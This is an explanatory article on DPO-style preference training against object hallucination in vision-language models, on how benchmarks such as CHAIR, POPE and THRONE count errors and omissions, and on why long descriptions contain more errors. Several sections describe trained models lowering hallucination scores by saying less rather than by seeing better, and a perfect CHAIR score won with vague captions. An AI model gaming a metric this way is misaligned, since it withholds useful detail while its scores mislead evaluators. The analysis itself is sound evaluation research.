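# Accuracy, detail and helpfulness in vision-language models trained against hallucination

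## Preference training against visual hallucination, and the question it raises

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text and responds in text. It can describe a photograph or answer questions about it. These models often mention things that the image does not show, an error known as hallucination. The most studied form is object hallucination, in which the model names an object that is not in the image.

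Preference training is a standard way to reduce visual hallucination. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same image, mark the better one in each pair, and adjust the model to make the better response more probable relative to the worse one. If the trained model hallucinates less, its text may depend more closely on what the image shows, or the model may name fewer things, and name them more cautiously, which leaves fewer chances to be wrong. Telling these explanations apart takes some knowledge of how the models work and what the training rewards.

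### From an image to a sentence

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book, divides a vision-language model into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them. LLaVA-1.5, introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), has a simple version of each part. It is now old and small, but much of the research on preference training uses it.

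The encoder is CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. It cuts a 336×336-pixel image into a 24×24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 pixels on a side. It turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), and its layers then mix information between patches, so the vector for a patch of brown fur also reflects the dog around it.

The language model works with word vectors and cannot use these image vectors directly, so the connector converts them. In the first LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the connector is a single matrix that multiplies each image vector to produce a "visual token" the same size as a word vector. LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network. In both versions, the language model, Vicuna, then processes the visual tokens as input alongside the words of the prompt.

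Vicuna then writes the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the visual tokens, the prompt and everything written so far. The program picks a token, appends it and repeats the step. The response ends when the program picks a special stop token, so a caption's length also depends on the model's predictions.

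These parts are trained in phases. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference*, a survey by Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), distinguishes pre-training, which fits image features to the language model; instruction tuning, which teaches the model to respond to requests; and alignment with human preference. LLaVA-1.5 went through the first two, with 558,000 and 665,000 examples respectively, and preference training adds the third.

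### Why the text can name absent objects

The next word depends on both the image and the words before it, and the words can outweigh the image. The language model learned from a great deal of text before it received any images, so it has strong associations between things that go together. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) give a small demonstration in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*. They showed a model a picture of a knife and a plate and had it complete a sentence that already mentioned the knife. When they added moderate noise to the picture, "fork" became more probable than the correct "plate". With heavier noise, the most probable word was "pixel". They attribute the "fork" result to how often such objects occur together in the training data.

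Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, list other causes: noisy training examples, the uneven frequency of different objects, and the large size of the language model relative to the encoder. Liu and colleagues observed that the original LLaVA tended to answer yes to yes/no questions, which they attributed to a lack of short-answer data in its training. They also found that the model hallucinated less when given higher-resolution images, so some hallucination probably comes from visual detail never reaching the language model. Preference training on text responses seems better suited to changing how the language model weighs the image against its habits than to supplying that missing detail.

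### A preference pair

Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, divide the data for this training into a prompt (the image with its text instruction), a chosen response and a rejected response. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the image shows two men in a small boat, and the instruction is to describe it.

- **Chosen response:** One man stands near the centre of the boat while the other sits and rows. The man in a headscarf is watching a television on board, and a few other boats are visible behind them.
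- **Rejected response:** The men have fishing poles. The man near the centre is sitting, and he is fishing. Both men are watching the television, and the other boats are still in the background.

The rejected response contains an invented object, a wrong attribute and a wrong relation. Most of its other wording matches the chosen response, which focuses training on the errors. But in the original wording, the rejected response is also eighteen words longer, so a model could move toward the chosen one either by checking the image for fishing poles or just by writing less.

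### The DPO loss

The usual way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised for text-only language models. DPO gives each response $y$ a score $s(y)$, and training minimises a loss computed from the two scores in a pair:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\bigr)\bigr], \qquad s(y) = \beta\,\bigl(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr)
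$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, which for a vision-language model includes both the image and the text. The chosen response is $y_w$ (the winner) and the rejected one is $y_l$ (the loser). $D$ is the collection of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it generates the response $y$, which is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in $y$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally of the model before this training. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. $\beta$ is a positive number, and lowering it lets the trained model move further from the reference.

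Each score compares the trained model with its starting point. Before training, the two models are identical, so both scores are zero and the loss for every pair is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 3 and lowers that of the rejected one by 7. With $\beta = 0.2$, the scores then differ by $0.2 \times (3+7) = 2$, and the loss for that pair drops to about 0.13.

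At each training step, the gradient pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, with a weight of $\sigma(s(y_l) - s(y_w))$. This weight is large when the rejected response has the higher score, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly affect training most, and pairs that it already separates well have little effect.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can fall while both become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls more. The survey by Yu and colleagues describes a variant, mDPO, with an extra term to keep the chosen response from losing probability. The loss also contains no separate check of the text against the image, so the model can learn whatever systematically separates chosen from rejected responses, whether that is accuracy, style or brevity.

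The older method is reinforcement learning with a reward model. Developers first train the reward model to predict which of two responses a judge would prefer. They then generate responses with the vision-language model and train it to favor those the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting far from the reference model.

DPO aims at the same goal without training a separate reward model. For any reward $r(x,y)$, the model that best balances reward against drift gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences sets the chance that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. The prompt term is the same for both responses, so it cancels, which leaves the expression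 inside the loss.

### The models that recur in the research

Several groups have applied DPO to LLaVA-1.5-7B, the version with seven billion parameters, and released the result. Because the base model is the same, comparisons between these models are mostly comparisons between preference data. Three of the methods rank responses that the model itself has written:

- **RLAIF-V**, by Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, splits each response into single claims, turns each claim into a yes/no question, and puts the questions to a larger open model, LLaVA-NeXT 34B. The response with fewer claims judged false wins. The developers discard some pairs with short winners, so that winners and losers differ by less than a word in average length, and they collect fresh pairs as training proceeds.
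- **CHAIR-DPO**, by Compagnoni and colleagues, samples two responses and runs an object detector on the image. The winner is the response in which a smaller share of the object mentions is missing from the detector's list. Ties are thrown out.
- **CSR**, by Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, builds responses sentence by sentence. The score of a sentence combines the probability that the model assigns to it with a CLIP measure of how well it matches the image. The responses with the highest and lowest totals form the pair, and the procedure runs for several rounds.

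The other two methods construct one side of the pair by editing:

- **HA-DPO**, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, has GPT-4 correct the model's own descriptions with the help of detailed human annotations of the image. GPT-4 then rewrites both versions in one style, because otherwise the model might learn to prefer GPT-4's manner of writing instead of its accuracy.
- **POVID**, the method behind the boat example, works in the opposite direction. It takes existing reference answers as the chosen responses and has GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, insert plausible errors to make the rejected ones. A second stage adds rejected text that the model produces from a noisy copy of the image.

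Neither RLAIF-V's ranking rule nor CHAIR-DPO's gives credit for the number of true claims, so a response that correctly names one object and stops gets a perfect score under either. RLAIF-V's length control reduces this problem, but a response can stay the same length while making fewer checkable claims.

### Two explanations of a lower rate

Suppose an image contains ten objects, and the base model names eight of them along with two that are absent. Two of its ten mentions are wrong, so its hallucination rate is 20 percent. After training, one model drops one of the absent objects and changes nothing else, which lowers its rate to one in nine, or 11 percent. Another model drops the four objects it was least certain about, two absent and two present, which lowers its rate to zero. The second model scores better, although it may recognize objects no better than it did before training.

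A model can make fewer unsupported claims because it commits itself to less, rather than because of better grounding, a closer dependence of the text on what the image shows. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) makes this point about trained models, reporting that RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO, CSR and HA-DPO all name fewer kinds of object than their base model. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) makes it about methods that intervene while the model is writing and involve no training, and calls the behaviour "risk suppression".

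The explanations imply different results on measures other than the hallucination rate. Two such measures are object recall, the share of an image's known objects that the caption names, and answer rate, the share of questions that the model answers instead of declining.

| Measure | Better grounding | Fewer and safer claims |
|---|---|---|
| Object recall | Holds or rises while errors fall | Falls together with errors |
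| Answer rate | Holds on questions that the image answers | Falls, even on questions that the image answers |
| General ability | Holds or improves, especially on fine visual detail | Stays flat, or falls where a task demands a definite claim |

None of these signs alone is conclusive. Recall can fall a little even when grounding improves. A model that names a fork whenever there is a knife will often be right, and if it stops guessing, it loses the correct guesses along with the errors. A lower answer rate is a fault only when the image contains the answer; declining to name the colour of a car outside the frame is correct. General ability is the weakest evidence of the three. A multiple-choice test forces a choice, so it may not show that a model has become less willing to answer, and a mathematics question may not depend on anything that caption training changed.

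The DPO loss allows both explanations to be true of the same model. A trained model might leave out the fishing poles because its text now follows the picture more closely, and leave out the boats in the background because shorter lists did well in training. It is therefore useful to ask how much each contributes to a given reduction in hallucination. The answer matters to anyone relying on the description. Zhao and colleagues warn that an invented detail in a medical description could lead to a wrong diagnosis. An omitted finding could do so too, and it is harder to notice because there is no false statement to check.

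## What hallucination rates count and what they leave out

Most hallucination rates divide the number of mistakes by the number of things the model mentioned, so they don't count objects the model left out. How much a reader can learn from a score depends on counting details that papers often cover in a sentence.

### CHAIR and object recall

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced CHAIR, the most common measure of hallucination, in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. They used COCO, a collection of photographs in which annotators marked objects from 80 everyday categories. The CHAIR scorer splits a caption into words, makes them singular and maps synonyms onto the categories. "Player" becomes "person", and in the version that *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) describes, "puppy", "chihuahua" and "poodle" become "dog".

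The scorer then looks up each object in a list of what the image contains. That list combines the annotators' labels with the objects that people named in reference captions. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both sources because the scorer counted too many hallucinations with either one alone. The annotators labelled only dining tables, while people writing captions say "table" for coffee tables too. Caption writers also leave out many objects that the annotators marked.

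For a caption $c$, let $m_c$ be the number of object mentions, counting repeats, and $w_c$ the number of those that are wrong. Let $D_c$ be the set of distinct categories that the caption names, $G_c$ the set of categories in the image, and $N$ the number of captions. Then

$$
\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\sum_c w_c}{\sum_c m_c}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{number of captions with } w_c > 0}{N}
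$$

The $i$ stands for "instance" and the $s$ for "sentence", because the captions of 2018 were single sentences. Three more measures use the sets instead of the mentions:

$$
R = \frac{\sum_c |D_c \cap G_c|}{\sum_c |G_c|}, \qquad H_u = \frac{\sum_c |D_c \setminus G_c|}{\sum_c |D_c|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2(1-H_u)R}{(1-H_u)+R}
$$

$R$ is object recall. $H_u$ is the distinct-object hallucination rate, in which each object counts once per caption. Precision is $1-H_u$, the share of named objects that are in the image. Lee calls the combination of precision and recall the set-level F1.

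Rohrbach and colleagues left omissions out of CHAIR because a caption is a summary, and nobody expects it to list everything. That was fair for one-sentence captions. Researchers now usually ask a model to describe the image in detail, and the answers are about ten times as long. Leaving out an object is harder to excuse in these descriptions because the prompt asked for detail.

### Six objects

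Suppose an image contains six objects, and a model could write six names whose chances of being right are 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50. If it writes all six, an average of 4.73 will be right, which is the sum of the chances. The other 1.27 mentions, about 21 percent, will be wrong, and recall will be 4.73 out of 6 objects, about 79 percent. If the errors are independent, the chance that all six names are right is the product of their chances, about 0.20, so about 80 percent of such captions will contain at least one error.

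The model could also stop sooner:

| Names written | Wrong mentions | Object recall | Captions with an error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three | 5.7% | 47.2% | 16.2% | 0.63 |
| First four | 9.3% | 60.5% | 33.0% | 0.73 |
| First five | 15.4% | 70.5% | 59.8% | 0.77 |
| All six | 21.2% | 78.8% | 79.9% | 0.79 |

The model sees equally well in every row. Going from six names to three cuts the share of wrong mentions by almost three quarters and the share of flawed captions by four fifths, and a paper that printed only those two columns would show a large improvement. (Independence exaggerates the fourth column somewhat. Real errors tend to come together, as when a model invents a whole place setting, and then fewer captions share the same number of mistakes.)

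Each row is a point on the model's precision-recall curve. Dropping the least certain names moves the model along this curve, while better grounding shifts the curve. Suppose training raised the last two names' chances of being correct from 0.60 and 0.50 to 0.85 and 0.80. Writing all six names would then give 12 percent wrong mentions at 88 percent recall. The original model can get its error rate below 12 percent only by stopping at four names, with recall near 60 percent. A CHAIRi of 12 percent alone therefore doesn't show whether a model has better grounding or just leaves out uncertain names.

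F1 does penalise the cautious caption here, but it also rewards some guesses that are more likely to be wrong than right. Adding a name raises the expected F1 whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. After five names F1 is 0.77, so a sixth name helps if it has more than a 38 percent chance of being right. Rewarding such guesses is a poor rule for tasks like describing an X-ray.

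### Repeated mentions

The example mentioned each object once, but real descriptions often mention the same object more than once. Lee found that 57 to 65 percent of the object mentions in COCO captions repeated a category that the caption had already named. CHAIRi counts every repeat and the distinct-object rate does not, so the two can differ widely.

A caption might mention a dog five times, a person three times, a frisbee once and a bench once, with only the bench invented. CHAIRi is 10 percent because one of the ten mentions is wrong, and the distinct-object rate is 25 percent because one of the four objects is wrong. If the model adds two sentences that each mention the dog twice, CHAIRi drops to about 7 percent even though the caption still includes the invented bench, and the distinct-object rate stays at 25 percent.

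LLaVA-1.5-7B shows the same gap on Lee's 500 images, with a CHAIRi of 14.4 percent and a distinct-object rate of 26.4 percent, which implies that an invented object gets, on average, a little under half as many mentions as a real one. This is plausible because the main subject of a photograph is usually real, while invented objects tend to be background details.

The choice of unit can also reverse a ranking. Of the two best models in Lee's comparison, RLAIF-V has the lower CHAIRi (3.39, against 3.90 for CHAIR-DPO) but a slightly higher distinct-object rate (7.4 against 7.3). F1 differs from both rates in a more important way. CHAIR-DPO's distinct-object rate is less than a third of the base model's, but its F1 is 76.5 against the base model's 76.9, because the lost recall cancels the gain in precision.

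### What the word list misses

CHAIR scores only mentions of objects in 80 categories. Lamps are not among them, so mentioning a lamp does not affect a model's score, whether or not the image contains one. Colours, positions and actions are not scored either. The scorer also matches words rather than claims, so "possibly a dog" counts the same as "a dog".

In *THRONE*, Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) collected some odd results of this matching. "Toilet seat" counts as a chair because "seat" is listed as a synonym for that category. If a description calls a fruit stall "inviting" to shoppers, the scorer records a hallucinated person, although the description doesn't place a shopper in the picture. By comparing the scorer with human judgement, they estimated that about 91 percent of the hallucinations it recorded were real. The other 9 percent matter little for a model with many real errors,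 but could matter more for a well-trained model if false alarms continue at a steady rate while real errors disappear.

They also point out that a model could get a perfect CHAIR score by naming one object correctly in the whole dataset and writing "A natural scene" for every other image. Training on CHAIR alone could therefore push a model toward captions like that.

CHAIR scores also depend on how the request is worded. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked the original LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". The second wording made the captions about 40 percent longer, and CHAIRi rose from 10.5 to 18.8. It also reversed the ranking of LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT. CHAIR scores from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless the prompts match.

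### AMBER

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a wider list of objects and adds a score for coverage. Its 1,004 annotated images come from the test sets of public datasets and from free image libraries, to reduce the chance that models had trained on them. The annotations cover 337 kinds of object, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025), and include background things such as carpet and floor.

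For each response, the scorer extracts the nouns and keeps those that appear somewhere in AMBER's full list of objects, which removes words like "picture" and "side". Call the result $R'$. Let $A$ be the objects in this image, and $H$ a list of absent objects that annotators thought a model might imagine there. Then

$$
\text{CHAIR} = 1 - \frac{|R' \cap A|}{|R'|}, \quad \text{Cover} = \frac{|R' \cap A|}{|A|}, \quad \text{Cog} = \frac{|R' \cap H|}{|R'|}
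$$

and Hal is 1 if CHAIR is above zero and 0 otherwise. Cover is AMBER's version of object recall, and Hal corresponds to CHAIRs. Cog is meant to pick out the errors that come from association, such as a fork beside a plate.

AMBER computes each score per response and then averages over responses. Compagnoni and colleagues point out that COCO evaluations usually pool the counts over all captions first. Suppose one caption has one wrong mention out of two and another has one out of eight. Pooling gives 2 out of 10, or 20 percent. Averaging gives 31 percent, because the short caption counts as much as the long one. A CHAIR of 7 on AMBER therefore measures something different from a CHAIRi of 7 on COCO, and the images differ too.

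The results for models from 2023 show why Cover is worth reporting. GPT-4V had the lowest CHAIR of the nine models, 4.6 against 5.5 for Qwen-VL, an open model from Alibaba. But it did worse on Hal, with errors in 31 percent of its responses against 24 percent for Qwen-VL. Cover explains much of the difference. GPT-4V named 67 percent of the objects and Qwen-VL 49 percent, so GPT-4V had more chances to make an error in each response. Yet the "AMBER Score" that Wang and colleagues use to rank models averages $1-\text{CHAIR}$ with a score on yes/no questions and leaves Cover out.

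### POPE

Li and colleagues responded to CHAIR's instability with a test that avoids captions altogether. POPE asks "Is there a chair in the image?" and accepts yes or no. The common version uses 500 COCO images with six questions each, three about objects in the image and three about absent ones. There are three ways to pick the absent objects:

- **Random:** any category that is not in the image.
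- **Popular:** the absent categories that are most frequent in the dataset.
- **Adversarial:** the absent categories that most often accompany the objects that are in the image.

Half of the correct answers are yes, so a perfect model has a yes ratio of 50 percent. The other scores need to be read alongside this ratio, because a model that always answers yes gets 50 percent accuracy and an F1 of 67. The original LLaVA's F1 of 69 on the random questions is less impressive than it looks, because the model answered yes 95 percent of the time.

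POPE penalizes wrong "no" answers as well as wrong "yes" answers, since a wrong "no" lowers recall. But it doesn't measure what a model mentions without being asked. In one of Kaul and colleagues' examples, a model correctly says that a fruit stall has no apples or oranges, then describes apples on the left and oranges in the middle. Kaul and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.2 across eleven models between POPE and their own measure of free descriptions.

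Asking about equal numbers of present and absent objects also makes models look more accurate. An image that contains three of the 80 categories lacks the other 77. A model that says yes to 5 percent of absent objects would report about four false objects if asked about all 77, more than the number of real ones, but it would usually make no mistakes if asked about only three. When Kaul and colleagues asked about all 80 categories on 5,000 images, the precision of LLaVA-1.5 fell from 82 to 59 percent.

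Some of POPE's labels are also wrong or ambiguous. Amirloo and colleagues' trained versions of LLaVA-1.6, the successor of LLaVA-1.5, mostly scored between 86 and 88 on POPE even when their other scores improved. When the researchers checked 100 supposed errors, they found that the official answer was wrong or disputable in as many as 20. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, relabelled all 500 images. Of the questions whose official answer is yes, 9.3 percent had the wrong label and another 13.8 percent were ambiguous. For questions whose official answer is no, the figures were 1.7 and 4.3 percent. Typical mistakes in the original labels are a scooter called a motorcycle and parsley called broccoli. One ambiguous case is whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

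The wrong labels alone would lower a flawless model's measured accuracy by about 5.5 points. That probably explains part of the plateau, which continues in newer models. *SHIELD* (2025) reports accuracies of 85.3, 85.6 and 86.2 on the adversarial questions for small versions of three successive generations, Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL.

For models trained against hallucination, the imbalance in POPE's label errors is a bigger problem than their number. Most of the wrong labels are yes where the right answer is no, so a model that correctly answers no is marked wrong. Of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested, InternVL2.5-78B, which answered yes 44 percent of the time, rose from twelfth to second place by F1 after the labels were corrected. The smaller InternVL2.5-26B, which answered yes 54 percent of the time, fell from first to tenth. If preference training makes a model answer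 no more often, some of the accuracy it loses on POPE may be due to wrong labels.

### MMHal-Bench

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced MMHal-Bench, whose questions are meant to be closer to what people ask. It has 96 images, each with one open-ended question. The questions fall into eight types, including counting, comparison, spatial relations and objects that are not in the image. GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 6, using a human reference answer and a short list of objects in the image. Ratings below 3 count as hallucinations.

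GPT-4 is not given the image in this set-up. It can only check an answer against the reference, so correct detail that the reference lacks looks invented. In one example from Amirloo and colleagues, the question was how many people are in the image, and the reference answer was four. The model answered that there were four: a man, a woman and two children. GPT-4 marked this as a hallucination and rated it 1. It also missed real errors, such as an invented side view of a backpack in an answer it rated 4. When Amirloo and colleagues compared two of their models, they disagreed with GPT-4 in 21 of the 96 cases.

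They then gave the image to a newer judge, GPT-4o, and left the rest of the test unchanged. This changed the results for some training methods, including one that mixes POVID's fixed pairs with fresh pairs sampled from the model during training. That method lowered LLaVA-1.6-7B's score from 2.95 to 2.83 under the original judge, which did not see the image, but raised it from 2.75 to 3.10 under GPT-4o. The trained model also named more of the objects in COCO images than before, as one would expect if the original judge had been marking down correct detail. With only 96 questions, differences of this size are partly noise, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

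*RLHF-V* (2023) also used human raters to decide which MMHal-Bench answers contain hallucinations, because GPT-4 could not do so reliably from incomplete annotations. The original judge, a GPT-4 version from March 2023, is no longer available, so *SHIELD* had to rescore the base model with a newer one. MMHal-Bench scores from 2023 and 2025 may therefore differ because of the judge. A judge that mistakes extra detail for error also favours models that give less detail, which is a problem when testing whether training has made models say less.

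### THRONE and HalFscore

Two later benchmarks score both the errors in a description and its omissions. One is THRONE, in which Kaul and colleagues replaced CHAIR's word matching with language models. A vision-language model first describes each of 5,000 COCO images. For each of the 80 object categories, three small language models then answer whether the description implies that the object is in the image. Each model answers three wordings of the question, and a result counts only if all nine answers agree. In Kaul and colleagues' comparison with human judgement, about 96 percent of THRONE's hallucination judgements were correct, compared with 91 percent of CHAIR's.

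The comparison with the COCO labels gives a precision $P$ and a recall $R$ for each category. THRONE averages these over categories, so that people and cars do not dominate, and combines them in a weighted F-score:

$$
F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}, \qquad \beta = 0.5
$$

Setting $\beta$ to 1 gives the ordinary F1, and setting it to 0.5 gives F0.5, which puts more weight on precision. In the six-object example, F0.5 is 0.79 for three names, 0.83 for four, 0.81 for five and 0.79 for six, so it is highest for four names, whereas F1 was highest for six. The choice of score can also change how real models rank. Before averaging over categories, InstructBLIP scores higher than MiniGPT-4 on F1 (72.5 to 69.0) but lower on F0.5 (71.5 to 76.1). Any single score of this kind fixes how much errors count relative to omissions, and the right weighting depends on who will use the description.

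THRONE still checks only a fixed list of objects. Kaul and colleagues repeated the test with the larger vocabulary of another dataset, Objects365, and got similar rankings, but neither version covers colours, counts or relations. The test also doesn't measure how specific a description is, so "a dog" and "a wet spaniel" count the same.

HalFscore covers more of a description's content. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 images with long, dense human descriptions in *PerturboLLaVA*. GPT-4o breaks each description into triplets such as (clock, on, wall) or (mirror, is, pink) and joins them into a graph of objects, attributes and relations. It does the same with the tested model's description, then compares the two graphs and lists the concepts the model invented or omitted. Precision is the share of the model's concepts that are not invented, recall is the share of the reference concepts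 that are not omitted, and HalFscore is their F1.

RLAIF-V looks quite different on this measure. Chen and colleagues report that it cuts LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRi from 15.0 to 4.7 but raises its HalFscore precision only from 53.3 to 57.7. HalFscore recall also rises, from 45.8 to 47.2, while Lee found that the same model's object recall on COCO fell by 12 points. Both recall results can be right, because a model that names fewer objects may say more about each of them, and HalFscore counts that detail. The two studies also used different images and methods of picking words, so it is hard to be sure of this explanation.

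HalFscore has a reference problem similar to MMHal-Bench's. Chen and colleagues define a hallucination as a concept that contradicts the human description, but their precision formula also equates precision with the share of the model's concepts that appear in that description. The definition and the formula agree only if the description is complete. A true detail that the annotator left out is neither a match nor a contradiction, so how it is counted depends on GPT-4o. Every concept also has the same weight, so missing a person lowers the score no more than missing a shade of pink.

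Chen and colleagues checked the scores against people's comparisons of descriptions. The correlations were 0.81 for precision and 0.78 for recall, while MMHal-Bench's correlation for precision was 0.72. These results are encouraging, but the check covered only four models. Both benchmarks also give only one point on each model's curve of errors against recall, as the rows of the six-object table do. A higher F-score can come from a better curve or from stopping at a better point on the old one. Telling these apart requires the base model's error rate at the trained model's recall.

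## Why longer descriptions contain more errors

In the six-object example, each extra name was less likely to be right than the one before it. Real descriptions follow roughly the same pattern. The objects a model names late are missing from the image more often than those it names early. Researchers disagree about why, and the reason matters for judging a model that has learned to write shorter descriptions.

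### The position effect

In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) collected descriptions of 500 COCO images from three large vision-language models (LVLMs), LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen-VL Chat and MiniGPT-4. They measured how far through the response each object was named, as a fraction of the response's length. In all three models, hallucinated objects became more frequent toward the end.

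Zheng and colleagues also tested how well an object's position in the response alone predicts whether it is hallucinated. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated object comes later in its response than a randomly chosen real one. It was between 70.5 and 71.1 percent for the three models, compared with the 50 percent expected if position were uninformative.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, found a stronger effect on 5,000 COCO images. They counted only the first mention of each object, which may explain part of the difference, since late repeats of real objects would otherwise blur the pattern. Their results include several newer models:

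| Model | Hallucinated share of objects | AUROC of relative position |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 26.2% | 88.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.1% | 84.7% |
| InternVL2-8B | 18.3% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.8% | 74.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 15.1% | 72.7% |

The effect is weaker in the newer models but still clear. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, position in the description predicted hallucinations slightly better than any of the five tested detectors that use the model's internal signals.

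The problem extends to events as well as objects. *Hal-Eval* (2024) reports that all the models it tested hallucinated more in long responses, and that invented events increased markedly.

### Length or context

A common explanation is that errors accumulate because the model conditions on its own words, so uncertainty builds up as the response gets longer. Zheng and colleagues argue that the cause is the model's growing reliance on context, especially the text it has already written, rather than length itself. In their account, new text has to fit what came before without repeating it, which pulls the model's attention both toward and away from the regions it has already described. They also argue that the description has to seem complete, so when the model runs out of objects it recognizes, it adds plausible ones.

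Their main experiments tested whether changing the context changed where hallucinations appeared. In one, they cropped each image to a central square with about a third of the original area. In the other, they added two sentences about the image to the prompt and asked for further details. Hallucinations came earlier in both cases, although this comparison used only 50 images because the cropped ones needed new annotations. In a follow-up, they kept the prompt at about four sentences, and hallucinations came earlier as more of those sentences described the image.

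These results count against the simplest length explanation, that a word is more likely to be wrong just because it comes later in the description. But they don't show that reliance on earlier text causes the errors. Cropping removes easy objects from the image, and the added sentences already mention them. In both cases, the model reaches the hard-to-identify objects sooner, and it would make more mistakes on those even if the earlier text had no influence.

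Chen, Yang and colleagues suggest that models may tend to mention large, obvious objects first and leave the small ones, which are harder to recognize, for later. When they asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the smallest or least obvious things first, hallucinations appeared much earlier, and position in the description became a poor predictor of them. The size of the shift varied between models.

Some of Zheng and colleagues' other evidence also fits both explanations. They found that attention maps (records of which image regions the model draws on for a word) tend to be more alike for two hallucinated objects in the same description than for real objects. An absent object has no region of its own to attend to, so its map would probably be diffuse whatever caused the error.

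A test by Chen, Yang and colleagues gives more direct evidence that text plays a role. They fed finished captions back into the model with a blank grey image and checked whether it still predicted each hallucinated word. It did for some of them, so for those words the preceding text was enough. *NoLan* (2026) compares LLaVA-1.5's next-word predictions with and without the image. The KL divergence between the two falls from 1.36 at the first token to 0.42 at the thirteenth. That fits a growing reliance on text, but thirteen tokens is only about a sentence, and the measurement doesn't count errors.

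Zheng and colleagues used their theory to design a method for reducing hallucination. They replace the stop token at the end of a description with "There is also", which usually makes the model invent an object, and flag earlier objects whose attention maps resemble the invented object's. They also prompt the model to imagine what lies outside the frame. The model then rewrites the description with the suspect objects made less probable. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this lowered the error rate (CHAIRi) by almost a fifth, from 14.6 to 11.9, while recall (80.3 to 80.1) and length (100.8 to 100.0 words) barely changed. This is only weak support for the theory, since any reasonably good way of spotting wrong objects would have a similar effect.

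*Cure or Poison?* (2025) reports similar evidence from a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL. Putting the instruction inside the image as written text lowered the model's CHAIRi from 8.8 to 6.7. The paper also reports that the captions became more detailed, but it illustrates this with only one example. The same change made LLaVA and InstructBLIP worse.

Xing, Li and colleagues (2024) propose a different mechanism in *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention*. Many language models encode word order in a way that weakens attention between distant tokens, so a model may make less use of the relevant visual tokens when it generates text far from them. The researchers pasted the same object at different places in a picture and asked models whether it was there. A model that read the image patches from top to bottom did better when the object was low in the picture, and so closer to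 the question in the token sequence, while a model trained with the order reversed did better when the object was high.

This is good evidence that distance matters, but distance is probably not the main reason for errors late in a caption. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 visual tokens, so the first and last patches are already 575 positions apart. A hundred-word description adds only about 130 more positions.

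Length alone is a poor explanation, and the experiments don't show how many of the errors come from objects that are hard to see and how many from the influence of earlier text. A cleaner test would keep the image and the object fixed and vary only the text before the object. The cause matters for preference training. If late objects are simply harder to see, stopping early removes real objects along with invented ones. But if earlier text causes the errors, training could make late sentences follow the image more closely without dropping any objects.

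### Learning when to stop

A model also has to learn when to end a description. In *Less is More*, Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) attribute some hallucination to training descriptions that contain more detail than the model can see. For LLaVA's detailed training captions, a language model turned information from human annotations and other sources into long paragraphs. These captions may mention objects the visual encoder can't make out, such as a small cup. A model trained to reproduce them learns to keep writing after it has described everything it can see.

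Yue and colleagues tested whether the image affects when LLaVA-1.5-7B stops writing. They kept the text at a fixed length and measured the probability of the stop token at the ends of sentences. Adding noise to the image, which leaves less to describe, raised this probability. Joining a second image to the first or hiding the first 30 tokens of the description lowered it. The model therefore seems to compare the text it has written with the image.

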